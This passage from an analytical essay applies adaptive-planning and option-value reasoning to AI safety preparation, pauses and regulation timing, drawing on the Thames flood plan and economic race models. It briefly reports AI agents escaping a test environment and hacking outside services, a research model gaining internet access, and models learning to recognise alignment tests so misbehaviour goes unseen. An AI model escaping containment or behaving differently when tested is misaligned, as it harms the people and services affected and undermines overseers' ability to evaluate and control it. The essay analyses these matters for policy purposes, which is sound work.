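2. Compare possible futures with that definition to find where today's arrangements would fall short.
3. List the possible actions. The Thames plan has seven options for the end of the century, from upgrading the Thames Barrier, which closes to keep out high tides, to building a new one downstream.
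4. Test each action in each scenario to find its tipping point, meaning the conditions under which it no longer meets the objectives. The date when this happens is the action's sell-by date, and it differs between scenarios.
5. Join the actions into pathways, in which a new action takes over when the previous one reaches its tipping point. The result looks like a metro map, with several routes to the same place.
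6. Choose a few preferred pathways that suit people with different priorities.
7. Choose signposts, which are the things to monitor, and set the trigger values at which each further action starts.
8. Write the plan, saying what to do now, what to do now to keep later options open, and what can wait.

After that, the planners carry out the immediate actions and hold the rest until a trigger is reached.

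The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) lists ten signposts, including sea level, the condition of the defences, the number of people at risk and public attitudes to flooding. Sea level at Southend rose by about 1.4 mm a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018. One tipping point is when the Thames Barrier closes more than about 50 times a year on average, which leaves engineers too little time to maintain it. Raising the walls upstream reduces the number of closures because the barrier can let higher tides through. If the sea rises faster than expected, the planned height of the walls stays the same but the deadline for building them becomes earlier.

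The planners then count back from each tipping point. In *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, the Environment Agency expects the barrier to stop giving enough protection against storm tides in 2070. Replacing or upgrading it will take many years of design and construction, so the agency has to choose an option by 2040. To keep all the options open until then, it needs rights to land for each of them, including some it will never use.

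The deadline for that choice used to be 2050. The Environment Agency moved it to 2040 to allow enough time for planning and approval, according to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. Both versions required the new option to be working by 2070, so the decision moved because the planners changed their view of the lead time. GIZ (2024), the German development agency, puts the lead time for a major change to the defences at 20 to 30 years, and the 2040 deadline allows for the top of that range. The Environment Agency also raised the time it allows for planning the downstream defences from 5 years to between 10 and 15.

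AI safety planners could easily make the same mistake about lead times, and they would have far less time to correct it. The Environment Agency reviews its signposts every five years, which is often enough when the sea rises by millimetres a year, but the whole window for AI safety preparation could open and close between two such reviews.

Counting back from a date also works less well for AI. Haasnoot and colleagues say the estimate of a tipping point only has to be roughly right, for instance 50 years away on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest. With a lead time of 30 years, the planner can then decide between 10 and 30 years from now. For AI, the earliest credible date for the window to close is so near that subtracting the lead time often gives a date in the past, so a planner has to rely more on observed signs.

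The method can still help a funder decide which signs to look for. Consider a foundation that mostly pays human researchers. Its present approach reaches a tipping point when AI labour does more useful safety research than they do for the same money. If the foundation needs six months to arrange contracts and computing power, it should look for signs that this point is about six months away. Cotra recommends that funders and the groups they fund repeatedly test how much of their own work AI can do, which would produce such evidence.

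The Thames plan shows that a public body can revise its deadlines openly and keep several expensive options open for decades. It doesn't show that anyone will act when a trigger arrives, because its largest decision is still ahead. Haasnoot and colleagues quote an earlier warning that no short-term result can prove that a planning method works.

### What an alarm would be worth

Cook and Corlouer also used their model of AI safety spending, described earlier, to estimate the value of a warning that AGI is about to arrive. They measured this value by the average chance that AGI goes well.

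| Alarm | Share of money the funder can spend after it | Gain over having no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Six months before AGI | 10% | 36% |
| One year before AGI | 20% | 56% |

The gains are relative, so a 36% gain would raise a 25% chance of success to 34%. The six months came from a guess about how far a less careful company would trail a leading one that was holding back its system for safety reasons. Cook thought the period could be anything from one month to two years.

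In the model, the prospect of an alarm raises the best rate of spending beforehand, even though one might expect a funder to save money for the alarm. This slightly surprised the modelers. The higher rate is probably due to their assumption that doubling spending on research during the alarm speeds that research up by only about 3.5%, while having done twice as much research beforehand speeds it up by 23%.

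In the model, the alarm always sounds, never sounds by mistake, and shows the funder exactly how far away AGI is. The model accounts for the worry that a real alarm might be false only by assuming that the funder manages to spend a small share of the money. That small share also reflects slow payments and assets that are hard to sell.

A real-world alarm would be worth less. If it sounded before only half of all arrivals, the gain would be at most 18%, not 36%. False alarms would reduce it further. A funder who spent 10% of the remaining money on each of five false alarms would have 59% left for the true one. The 36% is therefore best read as an upper estimate of what good warning signs are worth, though even a third of that gain would justify a lot of work on finding them.

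### Which signs could serve?

The higher the probability chosen as the trigger, the clearer a sign has to be. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 5% chance that the window is opening. A sign that is about twice as likely when the window is opening as when it isn't would raise that to 10%. Raising it from 5% to 50% would take a sign that is 19 times as likely. Ambiguous evidence can therefore be enough to justify a cheap first stage but far too weak to justify spending most of an endowment.

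Scores on standard tests are the easiest evidence to collect, but Cotra doubts that they could set off an alarm, because people replace each test with a harder one once it becomes too easy, and no score clearly means danger. Scores can also overstate what models can do. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 check of AI-written code that had passed the automatic tests in a popular benchmark. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of it. Tests of a model's behaviour have a different weakness. Another of these notes found in November that recent models are increasingly able to tell a test of their alignment from a test of their abilities. A trigger that relies on a model misbehaving in a test might therefore never fire.

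Cotra would rather know what share of the changes to a company's own code are both written and reviewed by AI systems. A rising share shows that the models are more capable and that the company trusts them with more decisions. Research can't become extremely fast while humans still have to approve everything, so she would also track how much management and approval passes to AI.

The clearest sign she proposes is observed productivity, meaning that a company makes discoveries faster than before, though she says this sign comes very late. By then the window is probably opening, and a funder with a six-month lag would have wanted the sign six months earlier. Earlier signs tend to be easier to dismiss. A staged plan can use an early sign to trigger the cheap step and a later, clearer one to trigger the expensive step.

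Some of this evidence now exists. Anthropic reported that its staff merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. The increase in research output is clearly smaller, but METR's Thomas Kwa argued from this figure in a July note that coding agents alone probably make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive.

In November, OpenAI published a different kind of measurement, the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, when it learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In a post for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. Until February 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

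AI speeding up its own development would produce a bend like this, but so could other causes. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform*, a forum reply to METR, that OpenAI had largely failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem it could apply two years of human research at once, with plenty of unused computing power. If that explains the bend, the fall should slow once OpenAI has caught up, whereas it should continue or get faster if AI is driving it. The next few models should help to settle this, but a planner with a long lag may not be able to wait for them.

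Two broader indices of AI capability show no matching break in the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes a similar split in an earlier speed-up, which appeared in three of the four measures it examined. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

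The loss figures are well over twice as likely if the window is opening as they are if it isn't. That seems strong enough evidence to justify cheap preparation, but not spending billions of dollars.

### When the number is almost the threshold

Even when a trigger is precise, it can be hard to tell whether it has been met. Suppose a government had promised to act once AI doubled the speed of research at a leading company. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report added that Anthropic's central estimate was just under two and that the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the main indicators.

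Nobody could say with confidence whether this trigger had been reached, and the company best placed to judge had an interest in the answer. METR also reports that much of the evidence it saw in private had several plausible readings. If the rule is to act once the speed-up passes 2, people can argue over small differences in the estimate. A rule based on probability avoids this. If the planner decided in advance to act at a 10% chance that the speed-up is above 2, and the chance is now 45%, the planner should act.

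Several triggers at different levels would also help. If a small response began at 1.5 and a larger one at 2, a dispute over 1.97 would affect only part of the plan.

Cotra wants companies to publish the evidence, because she thinks an agency of 10 or even 50 people would struggle to interpret it quickly and then persuade everyone else. She compares an alarm about AI to the one about Covid, which needed a conversation across society. She says it would be powerful for a well-known sceptic to look at the data and publicly change their mind. Companies have reasons to resist, since competitors would learn from the figures how fast each company is finding new ideas. They could report through a third party that publishes only the industry total, but there are so few companies that people might still guess individual companies' figures.

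### Hesitating over very large sums

Even a clear sign may not produce a decision. Rob Wiblin told Cotra on 80,000 Hours that if he ran a foundation with billions to commit, he could imagine dithering for a long time, because the early signs might fade and he would have spent $10 billion with nothing to show for it. Cotra agreed that such dithering could easily happen, even apart from the delays of a foundation's usual approval process.

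People can see a false alarm and know who ordered it, while the harm from acting too late has many possible causes. A manager may therefore fear a false alarm more than its actual harm justifies. If the manager gives that harm five times the weight it deserves, a trigger that should be 10% becomes 36% under the trigger rule.

Cotra expects the decision to be easier if AI has taken over much of the foundation's work. The staff would then know from experience how useful AI labour is, and would have more help in choosing projects. She worries more about uneven progress, where AI becomes excellent at mathematics or safety research but still makes bad mistakes in grantmaking. The right moment to spend might then come while everyone at the foundation still finds AI unreliable.

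A foundation's board could approve the first stage in advance, name the person who may release the money, and require a vote to stop the payment instead of a vote to make it. The money could still be wasted, but the board would have accepted that risk at a calm moment, when its members could weigh it against the risk of acting too late.

### Promises to stop

AI companies have a version of a trigger called the if-then commitment. A company promises that if its models reach a certain level of danger, it will take certain precautions or stop until it has them. Promises about using the window are vaguer. Wiblin points out that no company has said what fraction of its AI labour it would move to safety work.

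OpenAI has shown that a leading company can pause training. After its AI agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, it paused parts of its training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good results, remained on hold afterward. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said the slowdown may be the first public case of a leading company delaying a model specifically over cyber concerns.

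A second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. According to the company's November post *Managing frontier AI risk*, it paused because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, so the activation lag of a pause is very short. An eleven-day pause also loses fairly little if the alarm proves false, so it is reasonable to stop on modest evidence.

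However, both pauses came after something had gone wrong. In August, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it needed a broader approach than its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its if-then rules. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the July attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the state is right, better triggers would have stopped the work before the attack. An incident is a clear sign, but the first serious incident in the window might be irreversible.

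Anthropic's safety policy had committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever other companies did. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment, arguing that if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued, the world could end up less safe.

The trigger rule supports part of this argument. Suppose M is nine times F, so that a pause by every company is worth making at 10%. If a company that pauses alone prevents only a tenth as much harm, M falls to 0.9 times F and the trigger rises to 53%. Falling behind rivals would increase F and raise the trigger further.

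Critics reply that Anthropic is helping to create the race it gives as its reason. In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and over 1,000 people signed it within a week. The statement says that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the February decision.

Dropping a promise when it becomes hard to keep also defeats the purpose of fixing a trigger in advance, which is to bind people who will later be under pressure. Competition is the pressure that everybody expected. Without a fixed threshold, a company can also move towards danger in small steps and never reach a point where it has to decide. A company can still slow down without having promised to, although outsiders can't plan around that. Reports in December that Anthropic had delayed training its next model suggest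 that companies sometimes will.

A promise that depends on what others do would answer Anthropic's argument better than no promise. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed something close to this. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes his proposal, in which companies would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and no company would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

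One drawback of a limit on loss is that loss does not measure progress in the later stages of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A company that had reached the limit could put more effort into that stage, which has its own alignment problems, or use the time to find better training methods and then advance quickly once the limit was lifted. A limit that included the results of later training would be harder to get around, but those results have become the hardest to measure.

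## Why does option value lead some people to delay AI rules and others to build state capacity now?

People who reason from option value disagree about whether governments should yet turn the limits that AI companies have discussed into law. Some want lawmakers to wait until they know more, while others want governments to start building agencies and legal powers now. The theory can support either view because, as with climate policy, both waiting and acting can cause irreversible losses.

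### Two irreversible costs

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, weighs the two costs for pollution. The money firms spend complying with a rule is a reason to wait, and lasting damage is a reason to act early. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores both effects, so it can recommend acting too early or too late.

In Pindyck's example, a policy costs $2 billion and ends emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton does $20 of damage a year for as long as it remains, and 2% of the accumulated pollution disappears each year. At 4% interest, the policy's benefits are worth $2.5 billion today, so it passes a conventional cost-benefit test. But in ten years people will learn whether the yearly damage is $10 or $30 a ton, which are equally likely, and at $10 the policy isn't worth its cost.

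| Version of the example | Expected policy cost saved by waiting | Expected extra damage from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $1.33 billion | $1.24 billion | Wait |
| Only 1% of the pollution disappears each year | $1.33 billion | $1.49 billion | Act now |
| Damage will be $0 or $40 a ton | $1.33 billion | $0.82 billion | Wait |
| The government can recover 90% of the cost by repealing the policy | $0.73 billion | $0.82 billion | Act now |

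The case for acting early is stronger when the damage is more lasting and when the policy costs little to reverse. In this example, the government should act at once if repealing the policy would recover more than about 75% of its cost.

The irreversible cost of an AI rule includes what companies spend on complying and the useful products they never build. The lasting damage a rule might prevent could be as severe as permanent loss of control over AI. Sims notes in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that in environmental policy the economic cost is often the larger of the two effects. That may also be true of many everyday harms from AI, but it is much less plausible for an unrecoverable disaster.

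### The case for not passing AI bills

In *The Value of Waiting*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) sees value in letting the law lag behind AI. Legislators who reject a bill this year can still pass one next year, when they know more about where the problems are. This ability to wait is a real option, and passing a law uses it up, so the law should be worth more than the option.

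Rinehart adds that the US government can already act. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, and agencies can also recall products and enforce consumer protection law. He would leave speculative risks to the federal government instead of the states. For existential risks, he thinks detection matters more than prevention.

This argument is good for harms that people can notice and correct. If a hiring program turns out to discriminate, a regulator can order the company to change it and compensate the applicants. The argument is weaker when the window for preparation may close, because an option to legislate is worth less if it may expire, and Rinehart makes no allowance for that. His preference for detection also implies more government work than the rest of his essay suggests. Much of the evidence about the most advanced models is inside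 the companies, so somebody needs the authority to ask for it and the skill to understand it.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, share Rinehart's dislike of early, detailed rules, but they want governments to do a lot in the meantime. They assume that transformative AI could arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it, that a technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight, and that the institutions to provide that oversight take years to build. On these assumptions, a government that simply waits can still act later but may not be able to do so competently.

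Their proposals would impose little on companies:

- Companies would send sensitive information about their models to a federal office and publish the rest. Auditors would check their safety plans, and employees could report serious dangers without being punished.
- Governments would pay AI experts more and hire them faster. A reserve corps of private-sector experts could help in an emergency.
- Congress would give a permanent legal basis and more money to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models.
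- Agencies would be able to update important definitions themselves, and some rules would take effect only when a trigger occurred.
- The government would set voluntary security standards to help AI companies protect their models from theft, because it can't control the use of a model that a foreign power has already stolen.

SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, shows why definitions need to be flexible. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and changing that threshold would have required another bill. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind its best system.

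For the same reason, Winter and Bullock oppose a federal ban on state AI laws until Congress has decided what should replace them. Only 27 bills became law in 2023, so Congress would be unlikely to lift such a ban or pass federal rules to replace the state laws soon. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban from a budget bill.

### Is almost any expense justified?

Winter and Bullock call their plan radical because they want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on it. They argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of achieving nothing, the other 5% would justify it a thousand times over.

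If money is the only cost, people who want to build state capacity now are probably right to do so on any budget a government is likely to consider. Suppose a $1 billion programme has a 5% chance of cutting the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The expected cut is 0.005 points, so each full point costs $200 billion. That is about 0.2% of what the world produces in a year, which seems cheap. But the same reasoning would justify almost every programme, so a government can't use it to choose between them when something other than money is scarce.

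Skilled staff are scarce. Private employers can pay AI experts many times a government salary, and Winter and Bullock accept that bigger budgets alone won't fill the posts. An agency that hires a good model tester may be taking that person from an independent evaluator or a company's safety team. In that case, the public gains only the difference in value between the person's work in the two jobs, at least until more people have trained. A government can also pay for buildings and contracts without getting the skills to use them, as happened with the standby vaccine factories.

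Political attention is limited too. If Congress passes a few dozen laws a year, supporters of different AI measures compete with one another. Winter and Bullock describe information-gathering as a top priority, hiring as the most important part of building capacity, and a permanent, better-funded CAISI as the first step on testing, so a senator with time for only one of these would still have to choose among them.

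New powers can also do harm. Suppose a power has a 5% chance of cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and a 1% chance of being misused in a way that raises it by 0.5 points. The expected effects cancel out, so the power has no net benefit even if it is free. Because of this danger, Winter and Bullock deliberately leave wider emergency powers out of their plan. They point to a dispute in which the US Department of War appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. Yet a government might need much the same powers in a real emergency. Among other things, they suggest letting officials use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

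They make an exception for harm to innovation, which they think governments should avoid. They expect reporting rules to cause very little of it. A proposed federal rule, which the government later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. They concede that audits are a little more burdensome and that badly designed reporting rules could do real damage. So their claim is best read as support for very large budgets for measures that hardly restrict anybody, and it is much less convincing about political capital.

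### The case for binding rules now

Some people want strict rules immediately, such as a licensing system that lets companies develop only systems already proven safe. Their best argument is that the damage could be lasting. If the harm could be human extinction, a government that waits for proof may act too late, and even a small probability of extinction could outweigh large ordinary benefits.

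Winter and Bullock accept this in theory but doubt that it settles the matter. Restrictions in democracies might leave the research to authoritarian states, and advanced AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. They also think governments are bad at predicting technology. The personal computer made a 1992 US law on home taping mostly obsolete almost at once. Rules are hard to change, so mistakes like this tend to last. Winter and Bullock also say that a treaty banning advanced AI has no realistic chance in the near future, so people who want one should support better-prepared governments in the meantime.

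That last reply is persuasive, but slow lawmaking weakens the rest of their case. If Congress rarely passes anything, it may not pass a law in the few months between clear evidence of danger and the end of the window, so the option to regulate later is worth less than it looks. Their fourth assumption has a similar problem, because institutions that take years to build won't be ready if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and his colleagues expect.

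Rules that pass now but take effect only at a trigger would deal with part of this problem. They cost companies little until the trigger occurs, so less is lost if the danger never comes. Winter and Bullock mention such rules only briefly. For somebody who expects the window to open within a year or two, such rules probably deserve more political effort than a larger agency does.

### What recent state laws provide

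US states have done more than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027, require large AI developers to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks. Winter and Bullock point out that leading companies already published similar documents voluntarily. The laws also require developers to report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

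Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Winter and Bullock recommend moving to audits once transparency rules are working.

These laws mainly provide information, which should help outsiders notice that the window is opening, but somebody else will have to act on it. SB 53's new whistleblower protections cover only employees whose work involves catastrophic risk, and state governments generally lack the means to handle very sensitive technical reports. The Illinois audits don't begin until 2028, which is after the window opens on the shorter forecasts.

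### Learning by waiting or by using

Governments can also slow the use of AI instead of its development. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which many industries can adopt a new technology while society gradually learns how dangerous it is. The best policy is usually to adopt it slowly at first and faster later. Unregulated companies adopt it too quickly because they don't bear all of the harm. For example, a social media platform may profit from disinformation that is disastrous for democracy.

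They find that a faster-improving technology can call for slower adoption if the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's power. In a simplified example with invented numbers, using the technology this year brings a benefit of 10. There is a 20% chance that it is harmful, and people will find out next year. If it is, those who waited can avoid it, while those who adopted early can't remove it and lose four times what the technology is worth that year.

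If the technology is still worth 10 next year, the expected loss from adopting early is 20% × 40, or 8. This is less than this year's benefit of 10, so early adoption is worthwhile. If the technology's value doubles to 20 next year, the expected loss is 16, which is more than this year's benefit, so society should wait.

In the paper's model, a tax or limit that is the same for every industry helps but usually isn't enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, which covers an earlier version of the paper, reports that the researchers tentatively preferred a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions on particular industries.

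Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, questions whether waiting teaches people anything. His paper *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025) shows that if regulators learn about harms only from real use, it is generally better to adopt AI faster, so that problems appear sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if society can later stop using AI. Economic Policy's summary of his work, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to judge without releasing the product.

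Both models can be right, but about different harms. If a fault affects one user in 10,000, a trial with 100,000 users should reveal about ten cases, and the company can fix it before millions more people are exposed. A trial can't offer the same chance to fix a fault that ends human control, because people would be unable to correct it after the first case.

Even ordinary harms can spread widely before anyone understands them. In an article for Business & Finance, Gans recalls Thomas Midgley, who invented leaded petrol and Freon. Leaded petrol poisoned people, Freon damaged the ozone layer, and governments eventually banned both. A treaty allowed the ozone layer to recover, but nothing could undo the lead poisoning. Limited trials therefore seem sensible for most products, while the most dangerous models need tests that work before release. As noted earlier, models are getting better at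 recognising such tests. This strengthens Gans's case that some things show up only in real use, but it also makes real use riskier.

### When a rival may go first

The argument so far assumes that the decision-maker is free to wait, but competitors may not be. Mason and Weeds (2005), in *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?*, found that when investing first brings an advantage, and the first investor also gains from the second one's arrival, more uncertainty can bring the first investment forward.

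*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2026, first released in 2025) applies similar ideas to a two-player race for AGI in which one player deploys first and the other follows.

- V is the value of AGI if it is safe, and S is the share of V that goes to the follower.
- I is the cost of deploying it.
- π is the probability that it is safe.
- D is what each player loses if it isn't.

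The leader expects (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower expects SπV − (1 − π)D. The disaster hurts both equally, so (1 − π)D appears in both payoffs and cancels out when a player compares them. A player therefore prefers to lead once V reaches

I/((1 − 2S)π),

however terrible the disaster would be. But deploying is worth more than nothing only once V reaches

(I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π).

Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region. Suppose π is 80%, I is 10, D is 500 and S is zero. Each player wants to go first once AGI is worth 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only if AGI is worth more than 137.5. If AGI is worth 100, the leader expects to lose 30 and the follower expects to lose 100, so each would rather lead. Doubling D raises the upper end of the region to 262.5 and leaves the lower end at 12.5.

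A player who thinks its rival is careless has even more reason to hurry. If the rival's system has only a 70% chance of being safe, going first is worth an extra 50. The player would then deploy even a system with no commercial value to stop the rival from deploying its own. Tan concludes that a limited disaster (often called a warning shot) wouldn't slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

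One way to change them is to make the leader liable. Tan finds that an extra penalty of 2D would lead the leader to make the decision that is best for both players, because each player loses D in a disaster. He suggests that developers deposit money in advance and lose it if they deploy AGI without an independent safety certificate. He accepts that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but smaller deposits would still narrow the region.

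In his equation, the leader loses the deposit only if the system turns out to be unsafe, but in his proposal, the leader loses it for deploying without a certificate, even if no harm follows. In the example, a deposit of 200 that the leader is certain to lose would deter uncertified deployment as well as a deposit of 1,000 that the leader loses only if the system is unsafe. The smaller deposit makes the proposal more practical, as long as the certificates can be trusted.

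Tan's other remedy is to share the prize, and in the example the follower would need about 48% of it. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, objects that Tan's remedies need an enforcer with power over every competitor, and no world government exists. He proposes a voluntary broker that arranges deals between AI companies, charges a fee and spends it on safety research. But his proof that this would close the region assumes the research doesn't also speed up AI, which would be hard to guarantee.

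The cancellation depends on a strong assumption. Tan compares leading with following, so a player who holds back is certain to see the rival deploy, with the same chance of disaster. Suppose instead that the rival might hold back too, in which case neither gains or loses anything. With AGI worth 100, a player should deploy only if the chance that the rival would otherwise do so is above 30%. That threshold rises to 65% if D is 1,000 and to 93% if D is 5,000. A worse disaster therefore deters players unless they are certain about each other.

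Tan answers a similar objection by saying that his model describes a race already under way, in which the other side accelerates by default. That may be accurate, but the algebra can't establish that the United States and China, or particular companies, are in such a race. The comparison also leaves out how much safer another month of research would make AGI. Tan leaves the value of that delay to future work, so his paper doesn't calculate an option value.

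Other models suggest that racing is less inevitable. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, describes work by Fudenberg and Koh in which a high risk of disaster rules out perpetual racing. Gan also presents an illustrative model, which builds on the risk-ceiling model described earlier. In it, three competing companies finish development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served their joint interests would lengthen development to 69 months and cut that chance to about 4%. Most of the difference comes from the contest to be first, so removing the prize for winning has a larger effect than making each company bear the whole risk.

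Gan also looks at the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, the accord can make development safer but doesn't slow it, because each company still gains as much from going faster. Restraint by one company also achieves much less than a rule that binds them all. If these models are roughly right, the situation will change while a government waits to learn more, because the companies will keep advancing.

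### The cost of delay to people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) treats delay as harmful because advanced medicine might have prevented some of the roughly 170,000 deaths that occur each day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. Suppose people have an average of 40 years left to live, and safe superintelligence would extend that to 1,400 by keeping everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Launching it immediately would then lengthen the average life if the chance of it killing everyone were below 97%. If safe superintelligence added only 20 years, that threshold would be 33%.

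Waiting may be better than either launching now or never launching, because safety research lowers the danger. In Bostrom's basic model, the best time to launch is when the chance of catastrophe has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. The table applies this formula to two starting risks.

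| Yearly reduction in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Waits are longest when research moves at a moderate pace, because waiting achieves little if research is very slow and the work is soon done if it is very fast. In the second row, when the risk is 19%, waiting another year would lower it by about two percentage points. The average person's chance of dying during that year and missing a launch that would have succeeded is about the same.

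Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up for a while once people have AGI and can study the real system. In his models, the best course is therefore often to move quickly until AGI exists, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. If people can test the system during the pause, they should use the results to decide when to end it. This is close to the usual real-options advice, and it is a reason to have staff and computing power ready when the pause begins.

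However, someone has to be able to pause. Bostrom thinks the least risky pause is for the leading company to use up its lead, but he says leads are now only a few months long. A government moratorium could last longer, but it might drive the work into secret or military programmes, or never end. Bostrom's model counts the danger only at launch, whereas in Gan's model operating a powerful system is dangerous every month. If Gan is right, a pause that leaves the system running needs good containment.

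The results depend on whose lives count. Bostrom considers only people alive today, and he doesn't present the paper as a policy recommendation. He cites his 2003 work, in which he found that even a very long delay can be worthwhile for the sake of future generations if it makes extinction less likely.

### The facts in dispute

Disagreement about future generations is a matter of values, but much of what separates the other positions is factual.

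- Rinehart's advice works if serious harms will be visible while governments still have time to respond. Supporters of binding rules expect the first clear evidence to come too late. Past incidents offer some help here, since investigators can check how long a problem existed before anybody outside the company knew.
- Winter and Bullock need several years in which to build institutions. If the window opens in 2027, the measures that matter most are those that a government can finish in months.
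- People disagree about how easily governments can correct a mistake. A law that officials can repeal or adjust is less risky to pass, and a legislature that can act within weeks has less reason to pass one early. The US Congress seems to be slow at both.
- Acemoglu and Lensman's case for slow adoption is strongest if use does damage that people can't reverse. Gans's case for speed is strongest if use is the only way to learn and people can stop when they find a problem.
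- Tan assumes that a rival will deploy if the other player waits. Reliable inspections could show whether that is true, though he expects them to set off a sprint if they show that the rival is nearly finished.
- The length of Bostrom's pause depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger, and nobody has measured that. His own examples run from almost no progress to nearly solving the problem within a year.
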